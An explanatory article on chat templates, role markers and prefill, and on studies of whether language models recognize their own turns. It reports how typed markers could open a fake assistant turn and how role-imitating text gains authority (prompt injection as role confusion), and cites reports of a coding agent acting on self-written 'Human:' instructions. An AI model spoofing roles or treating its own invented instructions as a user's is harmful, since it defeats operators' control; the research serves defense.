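# Chat role markers and prefilled assistant turns as signals of who wrote a text

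## How a chat template marks who is speaking

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary) and predicts the next one. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models that their developers have trained further on conversations. To use one of these models, a programmer sends a list of messages, each with a role. A chat template, a fixed format, turns that list into the single token sequence that the model reads, in which role markers label each message as system, developer, user, assistant or tool output.

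Nothing in the format ties a marker to an author. A developer can put a sentence the model never produced after the assistant marker, and the model receives it in the same form as its own words. This leaves open whether a model can identify which parts of a conversation it wrote, and how. The answer matters for safety tests that present text written by others as the model's own, and for assistants that load notes from earlier sessions.

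### The transcript is the only record

A chat model keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the same is true of Claude by default. Continuing a conversation therefore requires sending the whole history again. A harness usually does this. It is the program that assembles a model's input, runs its tool calls and loads its memory files (text saved in one session for use in a later one).

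Both companies can also store the history on their own servers. Anthropic added this in beta on November 2, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Storing the history saves the developer some uploading, but it doesn't give the model a memory. OpenAI still bills every earlier token in a stored chain as input. Servers also cache intermediate computations for text the model has already processed. Up to rounding, these match what the model would compute again from the same tokens, so the cache holds no extra information about who wrote the text.

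The harness therefore determines what a model sees of its past. In *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*, Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) drew three versions of a simple tool-using agent. All three follow the same high-level design, but one leaves the model's earlier reasoning out of the history. Serving software can also remove reasoning. In vLLM, a widely used engine for running open models, the *harmony utils* code removes reasoning messages that come before the latest final answer, so the model rereads its old answers without the reasoning that led to them.

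### One conversation as tokens

Qwen, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, uses one opening marker and one closing marker for every message. The template file *chat template.jinja* follows this format and shows how it handles tools, which an assistant might use to check whether it is raining in Oslo when a user asks.

The sequence starts with the opening marker, which is a single token. The word "system" and a line break follow, both ordinary tokens. The developer's instructions come next, with a description of the weather tool, followed by the closing marker and another line break. The user's question is wrapped the same way, with "user" in place of "system". The template then ends with an opening marker, the word "assistant" and a line break.

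This unfinished stretch is the generation prompt. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Given this prompt, the model generates a tag that opens a tool call, some JSON (a structured text format) with the tool's name and the argument "Oslo", a tag that closes the call, and finally the closing marker. The server then stops generating.

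The harness now queries the weather service and gets back "rain, 6 °C". It renders the whole conversation again, with the tool call now part of the input, and adds the result. This template puts the result after the *user* marker, inside tags for tool responses. The harness then adds another generation prompt, and the model answers that it is raining and ends its message.

The finished sequence contains five messages. The model generated the content of two of them. Two others have the user marker, but a person typed only one of those.

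Qwen's more recent templates seem to keep this arrangement. *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, a third-party revision, reports that the official version crashes in long agent runs when every user-marked message is really a tool result, because the code searches for a user's question and finds none. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface (API) similarly return tool results inside a user message, according to *Create a Message*.

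Harmony, the format that OpenAI published in August 2025 for its open-weight gpt-oss models, has five roles. OpenAI ranks them by whose instructions should take priority in a conflict (the instruction hierarchy). In OpenAI's software package for the format, the system message holds the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the date and the level of reasoning effort. The developer role, which XTuner's *Chat Template Description* describes as an addition to the conventional three-role scheme, carries the instructions that other formats put in the system message. Every assistant message also has a channel label, which separates reasoning from tool calls and from the answer.

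| Part of the conversation | Qwen-style template | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | System message | Developer message |
| Reasoning | Between tags inside the assistant turn | Assistant message in the analysis channel |
| Tool call | JSON between tags inside the assistant turn | Assistant message in the commentary channel, addressed to the tool |
| Tool result | Between tags behind the user marker | Message with the tool's name in the role position |
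| Answer | Remaining text of the assistant turn | Assistant message in the final channel |

In Harmony, some role markers can also be the model's own output, because a gpt-oss model can write a reasoning message, close it, and open its next assistant message by itself. In OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024, a statement of intended model behavior that DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec* reproduces, the application always sets the role, while the model generates the content and the signal that ends its turn.

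Other formats have no assistant marker. Hugging Face compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models with the same base model. Zephyr has a token for each speaker, while the Mistral template brackets the user's messages, and the assistant's text is whatever comes after the closing bracket. Hugging Face warns that the wrong control tokens would make either model drastically worse, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about running gpt-oss without Harmony. The markers have no built-in meaning. A model responds to them because it was trained on that format.

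### Special tokens and the training loss

The opening and closing markers are special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that developers reserve for the format. When a user types out a marker, the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can either convert it to the special token or split it into ordinary tokens such as brackets and letters. Careful services split typed markers into ordinary tokens, remove them, or reject them, so typing a marker does not start a new turn.

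The serving software, not the model, provides this protection. Hugging Face's library can render a whole conversation as one string and tokenize it afterward. A marker that the user typed is then identical to one that the template inserted, so a user may be able to open a fake assistant turn if the developer doesn't filter user text. The role names don't need this protection, because an ordinary word like "assistant" works as a role only right after a real opening marker.

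Models learn what the markers mean during fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a general language model on formatted conversations. Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gave low probability to the token that actually came next. For chat data, developers usually count only the assistant's tokens:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and the mask $m_t$ is 1 for assistant tokens and 0 for all others. The user's words still affect every prediction because they are part of $x_{<t}$, but the model is not trained to write them. Developers exclude non-assistant tokens from the training targets because they want a model that answers questions rather than one that invents users' questions or guesses what a weather service will return.

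To apply the mask, the training code must identify the assistant's tokens. In an example from PyTorch's *torchrl.data.llm.add chat template*, the template wraps each assistant message in generation tags. The tagged span includes the end marker, so a model trained this way also learns when to stop. Masking is common, but Hugging Face's guide to chat templates passes the formatted chat to the ordinary language-modeling recipe, which by default scores every token.

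Because of masking, the model learns to produce only the text that follows the assistant marker. But the marker isn't evidence that the model wrote that text. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from finished examples, human writers or another model often wrote the assistant turns, so a model can train on a great many of them without having written any.

Researchers therefore need separate terms for actual authorship, and they borrow two from reinforcement learning. Text is on-policy if the model reading it generated it, and off-policy if it came from a person or another model. Which term applies depends on the model reading the text. A reply by Claude Opus 5.5 is on-policy when Opus 5.5 rereads it, but becomes off-policy if the developer moves the conversation to Claude Haiku 5.5. The distinction is also independent of role, since a user can paste a model's own answer into a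 user message.

### Two kinds of prefill

An assistant turn is any message with the assistant marker, whoever wrote it. Prefill is text that someone other than the model puts in an assistant turn. Anthropic uses the word only for text at the start of the current reply, but here it also includes whole earlier turns.

To prefill the current reply, the harness puts some words after the generation prompt and leaves off the closing marker, so that the model continues the same message. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the Latin word for ant and gives three lettered options. The developer starts the reply with "The answer is (", and Claude Opus 4.5 continues with the letter C. Anthropic used to recommend the technique, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, as a way to skip preambles, force formats such as JSON, and keep a character consistent in role-play.

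Some templates add prefilled text automatically. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that when a developer turns off reasoning in Qwen-3, the template starts the reply with an empty reasoning block. The template for QwQ, another Qwen model, starts the reply with an opening reasoning tag, which forces the model to reason. So a reply can begin with a few tokens that the model didn't choose, even when the developer hasn't prefilled anything. When a developer does prefill a reasoning model's reply in Hugging Face's library, text in the answer field closes the reasoning block before generation starts, while text in the reasoning field leaves it open for the model to continue.

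The other kind of prefill is a complete assistant turn, with its closing marker and at least one message after it. Developers use it to supply examples, such as a few made-up questions with answers in the desired tone or format. They also use it to resume a conversation that started with another model. Anthropic's API merges consecutive assistant messages into a single turn, so a boundary that the developer sees in the message list can disappear before the text reaches Claude.

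According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept a prefilled reply, and all others return an error. The change arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 among the models that reject prefilled replies. On Anthropic's own platform, the only models that still accept them are Claude Haiku 4.5 and, until January 22, 2027, Claude Opus 4.5.

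The one exception is for replies cut off by a safety refusal. Anthropic gives some developers a credit token for retrying these on a different model, and with that token they may append the partial reply as an assistant message, even if the new model otherwise rejects prefills. The partial reply is off-policy by design, because a different Claude model wrote it.

Support for prefilled replies varies by provider. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, from a library that gives developers one interface to many providers, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting them, though only Anthropic's older models still do. OpenAI and Google are not on the list. People who run open-weight models can prefill replies without a provider's support because they control the token sequence themselves, and one of Hugging Face's standard tools treats a final assistant message as a prefill by default.

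Even Anthropic's newest models still accept made-up *earlier* assistant turns. Anthropic's guide states that these turns don't have to come from Claude, and gives an example request to Opus 5.5 with an invented assistant greeting.

### Role markers and author labels

Some developers had used prefills to resume an interrupted reply. In its Sonnet 5.5 guide, Anthropic suggests moving the partial text into the user's message instead, with a sentence explaining that the model's previous response was interrupted and ended with that text. The partial text then follows the user marker rather than the assistant marker, and the added sentence attributes it to the model.

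Such a sentence is an author label, meaning ordinary words that state who wrote a text. Anyone who can get text into the input can write a label, truthfully or not, but in a well-run service only the harness and the model can produce role markers. A label can also conflict with a role marker. For example, when a memory file arrives in the user role under the heading "your saved note", the marker indicates that the user wrote it, while the label indicates that the model did.

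Nothing checks either signal against the facts before the model reads it. Anthropic checks the origin of only part of an assistant turn, the thinking blocks, which store the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, each thinking block records which model produced it, and the API tests whether anything earlier in the conversation has changed since. The API silently drops blocks that the current model can't read. If someone has edited the history, it rejects the request by default on accounts opened since August 31, 2026. These checks run in software outside the model. They don't cover the visible text of the turn, so developers can still invent it.

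There are four main views on how a model identifies who wrote a text when it has no proof. The first is that the assistant marker is decisive, so the model treats any text that follows it as its own. The second is that style is decisive, so the model attributes text that sounds like an assistant to the assistant, whatever its marker. The third is that the order of the messages and the boundaries between them influence the model more than the role names do. The fourth is that a model assigns unusually high probability to text it actually produced, and that this affects its behavior even when the markers and labels are identical.

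## The view that the assistant marker tells a model which text is its own

On this view, a model treats the text that follows the assistant marker as its own and everything else as someone else's. Training gives some reason to expect this. Developers usually compute the loss only on assistant tokens, so the marker separates the text a model learns to produce from the text it only reads. The marker is also usually accurate, since most assistant turns in ordinary use contain the model's own replies.

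Testing this view requires changing the marker while keeping the text the same. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, did this with 25 open-weight chat models from 14 developers. Their results are the best evidence for the view, although one of their checks suggests that "the marker" has to include more than the word "assistant".

### One text under three roles

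Li and colleagues wrote 150 short descriptions, each 49 to 65 tokens long. One lists the entries on a ledger page. The descriptions contain no "I" or "you", no role names and no instructions. Each appears in three conversations, once as an assistant message, once as a user message and once as a system message, all formatted with the model's own chat template. In the main version of the test, the description opens the conversation and a user's question follows. In a second version, which they call natural order, the user first asks for a short description, so the text looks like a reply.

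They use an analogy from biology to separate two abilities. A singing cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps, but few species pass the mirror test. They liken the cricket's ability to the self-index, a difference between a model's internal states for assistant-marked text and for the same text under other roles. Passing the mirror test corresponds to self-reference, the model's ability to recognize which messages are its own.

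A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which every layer of the network updates. Li and colleagues treat this state as a sum of three parts. For one token at one layer, in a message with role $r$, their equation amounts to

$$h_r \approx c + a_r u + \varepsilon_r$$

The term $c$ is the content, which is the same in all three conversations. The offset $u$ is the self-index, and its coefficient is 1 when the role is assistant and 0 otherwise. The term $\varepsilon$ contains everything else that depends on the role. If $u$ is large compared with $\varepsilon$, the user and system versions of a description have similar hidden states, and the assistant version has a different one.

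Later computations read a hidden state along particular directions, and one that reads along $w$ picks up the offset in proportion to $w \cdot u$. A model can report the last number in a message using directions where this product is close to zero, so its answer will be the same under every role. To say who wrote the message, it needs a direction aligned with $u$. A model could therefore carry the offset without ever using it to identify the writer, but a model without the offset could not identify the writer in this way.

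### Three measurements of the offset

The first measurement is geometric. Let $D_{US}$ be the distance between the hidden states of the user and system versions of a text, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ the distances from the assistant version to each of them. Li and colleagues compute

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

This ratio is 1 if the three versions are equally far apart, and it shrinks as the assistant version moves away from the other two. They also compute matching ratios for the user and system roles. A layer carries the self-index if the assistant ratio is the smallest of the three in at least 80% of 75 descriptions not used in any fitting. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network meets this standard, either on the description itself or at the last token before the model's reply.

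In 13 of the 25 models, the assistant version of a description is offset from the user and system versions. The clearest case is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Before the first layer, its vectors for the words "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart. The ratio of the user-system distance to the assistant's distance from those two is 0.98. After the first layer, the same ratio measured on the description is 0.26, so the assistant version is about four times as far from the other two as they are from each other. The assistant version stands apart at all 64 layers for all 75 descriptions. The offset also points in a similar direction across descriptions, which suggests that it is a general mark rather than a quirk of each text.

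The second measurement uses the model's predictions. A model predicts a next token at every position of the description, even if nobody asks it anything. Li and colleagues compared these predictions under different roles using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they come apart. For a small difference $\delta$ between two hidden states at the last layer,

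$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. Doubling $\delta$ quadruples the divergence. So if the geometry is right, changing the role from user to assistant should produce a divergence about $1/R_A^2$ times as large as changing it from user to system. Across the 25 models, the two quantities ranked the models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94). The fitted exponent was 1.57 rather than 2, but its 95% interval, 1.25 to 2.13, includes 2.

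Third, Li and colleagues measured whether a header's effect lasts through the message, since it might affect only the first few tokens. They calculated how much of the difference between versions in the first third of each description remained in the last third. In Qwen3.8-27B, 99% of the difference between the assistant version and the others remained, compared with 50% of the difference between the user and system versions.

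Any earlier word could have some effect on the text after it, so the researchers also needed a baseline. They put a framing sentence before the description and changed one ordinary word in that sentence, such as "hospital" to "school", while keeping the role the same. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference caused by this change kept 39% of its size.

The offset is less pronounced in most of the other models. Among the models that recognize assistant-marked messages as their own, the divergence for the assistant role was typically 5.1 times the divergence between user and system. That ratio was 1.3 in models that have the self-index but don't recognize the messages. It was 0.46 in the twelve models with neither, so changing "user" to "system" altered their predictions more than changing it to "assistant" did.

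### Which models answer "you"

To test recognition, Li and colleagues followed the description with a multiple-choice question about who wrote the previous message. The options were "you (the AI assistant)", the user, and the system, in varying order. They measured the probability the model gave to each option's letter when it answered without written reasoning, and used its final answer when it reasoned first.

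Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B answers "you" with probability 0.77 when the description is in an assistant message, and at most 0.07 when it is in a user or system message. With reasoning, the figures are 0.96 and 0.00. Seven of the 25 models recognize assistant-marked messages in at least one mode, and all seven have the self-index. Six others have the index but don't recognize the messages, and twelve show neither.

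If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance that all seven recognizers would fall among the thirteen models with an index is

$$\binom{13}{7} \Big/ \binom{25}{7} \approx 0.004$$

Li and colleagues also found the pattern in natural order, which they tested on 17 models. Reasoning didn't make up for a missing index. Eight of the twelve models with neither ability have a reasoning mode, and in that mode they claimed at most 8% of assistant-marked messages as their own. General capability doesn't seem to explain the split either, since the split showed no relation to scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

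A model can have an index without recognition. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6V-Flash has the index at all 40 layers, but without reasoning it answers "you" with probability 0.55 for assistant-marked text and 0.54 for other text. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's probabilities without reasoning are also nearly equal (0.15 and 0.14), but after reasoning it attributes 66% of assistant-marked messages to itself and none of the others.

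The count of seven models deserves less weight than the strongest cases. A model counts as recognizing its messages if its rate of "you" is at least 10 percentage points higher for assistant-marked text than for text marked with any other role. LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passes with 17% against 5%, even though it doesn't identify most of its assistant turns as its own. Only four of the seven models identify more than half of their assistant turns as their own.

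The clean split also depends somewhat on the cutoff. Moonlight-16B-A3B has no index by the 80% standard, but it answers "you" with probability 0.66 for assistant-marked text and 0.59 for other text, so a cutoff of 0.06 would have made it a counterexample. The models are also not independent, since two of the seven recognizers are gpt-oss models and two are Qwen3.8 models. The figure of 0.004 therefore probably overstates the evidence.

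### Removing and installing the index

Li and colleagues edited the offset directly in six of the seven recognizers, because a pattern across models can't show that any model uses it. They tested Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning.

At each layer, they subtracted the hidden states of a text in a user message from those of the same text in an assistant message. They then found the eight directions along which these differences were largest. The edit is

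$$x \leftarrow x + (yB - xB)B^{\top}$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state to change, $y$ is the state at the same token when the same text has the other role, and $B$ holds the eight directions. The edit replaces the components of $x$ along those directions with those of $y$ and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged. Removal gives an assistant message the values of its user version, and installation does the reverse. Both edits apply to the description, the tokens that close it and the user message after it, but not to the role header.

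The table gives each model's rate of "you" before any edit and the share of the gap between the two rates that each edit closed. A share above 100% means the edit overshot.

| Model | "You" before edits, assistant / user message | Removal | Installation | Removal along random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 / 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 / 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
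| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Removing the directions brought the rate of "you" down to 0.07 or less in every case. Installing them made gpt-oss-120b claim roughly half of the user's messages as its own, but had little effect on GLM-5.3-Flash, even when Li and colleagues raised the number of directions from eight to 64.

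The random directions control for the possibility that any edit of this size would disrupt the answer. They had almost no effect in the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models but closed a fifth to a third of the gap in MiMo and EXAONE, so the evidence from those two is weaker.

The edits left other abilities intact. Every model was at least 93% correct under every role and every edit when asked for the last number in the description or for the product of two unrelated numbers. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, exchanging the values of user and system messages raised the rate of "you" by at most 0.10, so producing a claim requires the assistant's values in particular. The edits in these models worked mainly at the tokens that close the message, which would make sense if the model gathers information about a message's source at its end, where it is available to later tokens.

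In a related finding, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) isolated a "conversational-role direction" that affects whether a model corrects an error in its own turn.

### A game that never asks who wrote the message

The multiple-choice question mentions authorship, so a model might use the offset only when asked about authorship. Li and colleagues designed a number-guessing game to check this. One player, the setter, thinks of a number, and the other guesses it. After the user suggests a round, the next message contains something like "I'm the setter for this game" and the number of attempts. The user then says it is the model's turn.

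If the announcement is in an assistant message, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is in a user message, the model should guess a number. The model has to work out its role from the source of the announcement without being asked to identify that source.

Each model first played eight trial games without edits, and Li and colleagues continued with a model only if it distinguished the two cases and could answer a control question. MiMo and EXAONE failed under both versions of the instructions because they acted as the setter in nearly every game, regardless of who had made the announcement. Both had passed the recognition test, so a small preference for "you" in a multiple-choice question doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it.

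The other models acted as the setter in every trial game with an assistant announcement and in none with a user announcement. The next table shows how much the edits changed the share of games in which the model acted as the setter. Each cell gives the share under the first version of the instructions, then under the second.

| Model | Removal from an assistant announcement | Installation into a user announcement |
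|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.00, 0.00 | +0.05, +0.25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −0.41, −0.04 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.53, −0.36 | +0.56, +0.72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | not run, −1.00 | not run, +0.20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −0.08, 0.00 | +0.52, +0.66 |

Random directions moved the share by at most 0.02. Of the 18 fitted edits, 13 moved it the right way and none moved it the wrong way. This is strong evidence that gpt-oss-20b uses the same offset to answer the question and to choose its role.

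Without reasoning, removing the eight directions stops Qwen3.8-27B from attributing assistant-marked text to itself in the multiple-choice test, but it doesn't change the model's role in the game at all. The model must therefore use some other information to identify who made the announcement. It may read the role header directly, since the edits leave the header alone, or the eight directions may miss part of the offset in this setting. The marker still determines the role in either case, but the lack of change is evidence against the idea that a single small set of directions carries all of a model's information about the source.

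### How much of the marker is the role name

Li and colleagues discuss seven alternative explanations of their results. The edits and the game address four of them: that models don't use the fitted directions, that models use them for only one question, that editing them damages how models read the message, and that editing them damages computation in general.

The other three explanations concern the unedited models. User and system messages also differ from each other by more than an ordinary word would explain, but by a similar factor whether or not a model has the self-index. This counts against the idea that any two roles differ as much as the assistant role does from the others. The twelve models without an index also trained on an assistant format, and their assistant text doesn't stand out, which suggests that training on the format isn't enough to produce the difference.

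The third possibility, that the template's formatting sets the message apart, is harder to dismiss. In many templates, an assistant message differs from a user message by more than its role name. The templates of all seven recognizers insert extra formatting before the text of an assistant message, which is a channel label for the gpt-oss models and an empty reasoning block for the other five. Of the thirteen models with a self-index, only phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have templates with no extra formatting, and neither recognizes its messages.

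When Li and colleagues left the empty block out of Qwen3.8-27B's assistant message, the probability of "you" with reasoning off fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The assistant version was distinct from the others at only 9 of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the network, so by the study's standard the model no longer had a self-index. In this mode, the model's answer depends largely on an empty pair of tags, and the role name alone has little effect.

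They answer that installing the values creates the claim in a user message, which has no such block. But those values come from a run in which the block was present. The experiment shows that the values are enough to produce the answer "you", but not whether the role name or the block caused them.

In other models, the role name has more influence. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B still identifies 63% of its assistant messages as its own without the reasoning block. When Li and colleagues hid the channel label from later tokens in the gpt-oss models, the rate of "you" fell from 0.77 to 0.61 in the smaller model and from 0.97 to 0.94 in the larger. Google's Gemma-4-31B has no extra formatting and fails the main test, but it recognizes its messages in natural order. The view is therefore easier to defend if "the assistant marker" means everything that a template adds to an assistant turn. In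 that case, a harness setting that strips reasoning blocks from earlier turns could change whether a model recognizes those turns as its own.

The template could also account for much of the apparent difference between model generations. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index. Li and colleagues conjecture that the index forms in training that rewards a model for keeping its own records apart from other text, such as reinforcement learning in an agent harness. However, the older models' templates don't add the empty block in these tests. Without that block and with reasoning off, the assistant version of the description stands apart in 9 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 6 in Qwen3.6-27B and 13 in Qwen3.5-27B. With reasoning on, training does seem to matter, because the older models identify at most 2% of their assistant messages as their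 own.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a different signal, how concentrated a model's predictions become as it reads its own text, in checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-32B. After supervised fine-tuning, the predictions became concentrated only when the text followed the assistant marker. After a later stage that trained the model on preferences between answers, this also happened without the marker. These results also suggest that a model's reliance on the marker can change during training.

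### Speakers without a fixed "assistant" slot

Two studies looked for something like a special place where models store what the assistant said, and didn't find one. One might expect such a place if models generally marked assistant text as their own.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, had the user and the assistant take turns describing fictional characters, and trained classifiers to read the characters' traits from the hidden states of Qwen3-32B. The model kept separate representations, or "slots", for the current character and the one just before. Another slot held characters that the current speaker, whether user or assistant, had described earlier. No slot belonged permanently to either role, and the model did not treat the assistant's descriptions of itself differently.

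Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. The model represents the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's along different directions, but it uses the same pair of representations whichever speaker is the assistant. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with the names of generic characters gave much the same result.

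Both findings are compatible with the self-index, because a model could store traits and emotions by relative position and still add a separate mark to assistant text. But they suggest that a model could also keep track of its own turns without a permanent label for "assistant". While writing a reply, it could identify the earlier assistant messages as those from "the same speaker as now".

### Closed models and text the model really wrote

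Li and colleagues tested no closed models. Their measurements of hidden states require access to a model's weights, but the multiple-choice question and the unedited game require only its answers. Anyone could run these two tests on Claude, because Anthropic's API accepts assistant turns earlier in a conversation that Claude didn't write.

The available reports from Claude users are anecdotal, but they seem to count against this view. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave itself instructions and then attributed them to the user. Young reported on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs on its own, sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it. If those messages were still in the assistant's turn, the model attributed assistant-marked text to someone else. But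 the software running the model may have moved them behind a user marker, in which case the model followed the marker and the error was in the software.

A larger gap is that none of the 150 descriptions came from the models under test, so every answer of "you" was wrong about who wrote the text. These errors partly support the view, because the marker was enough to make some models identify text they hadn't written as their own. But the errors can't show that a model needs the marker to recognize text it did write.

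At least one model doesn't need the assistant marker to claim text it wrote. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) pasted one-sentence news summaries into a user message and asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written them. It answered yes for its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and answered no for human-written ones almost every time. But the probability of a yes was similar for summaries by other chat models, so it may have recognized a kind of writing rather than its own work.

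Li and colleagues kept their descriptions as neutral as possible, so the style of the text had little chance to compete with the marker. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained role probes to read the apparent speaker from a model's hidden states. They report that style dominates when it conflicts with the marker.

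## The view that models judge the speaker by style

Speakers usually differ in style. Users ask short questions, tools return data, and a reasoning model writes itself clipped notes like "Must keep it short." A model could use these differences to identify the speaker without relying on the role marker. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue that models do this, and that they go by style when it conflicts with the marker. They call the result role confusion, meaning that the model treats a text as coming from the role the text imitates and gives it that role's authority.

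Their main evidence comes from hidden states, so the argument depends on how they measured them.

### How to build a role probe

A role probe is a simple classifier that takes a token's hidden state and estimates which role the model assigns to that token. If the probe is trained on real conversations, with each token's actual role as the correct answer, it can learn to detect style instead, because a message's style almost always matches its role marker. It could identify user messages perfectly by detecting questions, and its accuracy wouldn't show whether the marker had affected the hidden states.

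Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by training on text that belongs to no speaker. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made a copy for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant answer and tool output. Each copy had the markers that the model's own template uses for that role. They ran the copies through the model and kept the hidden states of the passage, but not those of the markers. At each layer, they then fitted

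$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state of one token, and $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the weights the probe learns for role $r$. The probabilities for all the roles add up to 1. Every passage appears under every role, so the probe cannot identify the role from topic or wording. It can succeed only if the marker changes the hidden states of the text that follows it.

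Position could still reveal the role. In many reasoning models, the answer comes after a reasoning block in the same assistant turn, so answers start later in the sequence. The researchers put random filler in that block and matching filler at the start of the other copies.

A probe had to pass two checks to be accepted: being accurate on web passages outside its training set, and identifying the speakers in real, correctly marked conversations. The second check is weaker than it looks, because a probe that responds to style would also pass it.

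### One conversation with three sets of markers

The first test used a short conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes and then whether a beginner in Austin should grow them indoors or outdoors. Ye and colleagues prepared one version with the correct markers, one with no markers, and one with the entire conversation as a single user message. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to each text's original role.

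| Text | Correct markers | No markers | All marked as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

In the third version, the probe gave the reasoning a 2% probability of being user text, and the answers 1%. If the marker were decisive, that version should have scored as user text throughout. The second version's result is just as surprising, since that version has no markers and the probe learned only from differences between markers.

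These figures come from one conversation in which gpt-oss-20b wrote the reasoning and the answers itself, so the high scores could reflect real authorship rather than style. Another measurement makes this less likely and suggests that a good imitation is enough. When a different model imitated gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and the imitation appeared in user messages, it scored 79% as reasoning, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-20b's genuine reasoning in the same conversations.

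The meaning of a high score is less clear. Using the same text for every role prevents the probe from learning style as a clue, but it doesn't train the probe to ignore style. Ordinary web text rarely sounds like a model's private reasoning, so the training data had few examples that would separate reasoning style from the reasoning marker. If both shift the hidden state partly in the same direction, the probe will score them alike, even if the hidden state distinguishes them along some other direction. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, calling the two the same feature only "up to overlapping linear projections". The 85% score shows that style strongly affects what the probe measures, but not that the model no longer represents the marker.

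### What counts as style

"Style" could mean vocabulary, grammar or tone. To separate these, the researchers had a language model rewrite the imitated reasoning, changing one feature at a time and preserving the argument. The reasoning score started at 79%. Replacing "we" and "us" lowered it only to 75%, while replacing the phrase "The user" lowered it to 65%. Turning the clipped fragments into normal sentences lowered it to 42%, the largest effect of any single change. A full rewrite lowered it to 20%.

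One of these cues comes partly from the template. gpt-oss-20b has separate tokens for "The" with and without a space before it. Reasoning starts immediately after a marker, so a reasoning message that begins with "The" uses the token without a space. That token alone raises the reasoning score considerably, and the one with a space does not. A probe that responds to the token without a space may be detecting the start of a message as much as a writing style.

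### User text inside a tool message

Ye and colleagues then tested four models on 200 conversations with messages from real users. They compared using the correct markers with marking the whole conversation as tool output. The table gives the scores for the users' messages.

| Model | Scored as user, correct marker | Scored as user, tool marker | Scored as tool, tool marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
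| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Text in the assistant's style was at least as resistant in most cases. It still scored between 85% and 98% as assistant text when it was marked as tool output. The results were similar across the layers of each network.

This is better evidence than the gardening conversation because it covers more text and three model families. People wrote the user messages, so the models can't have been recognizing their own output there. But all four models are fairly small, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

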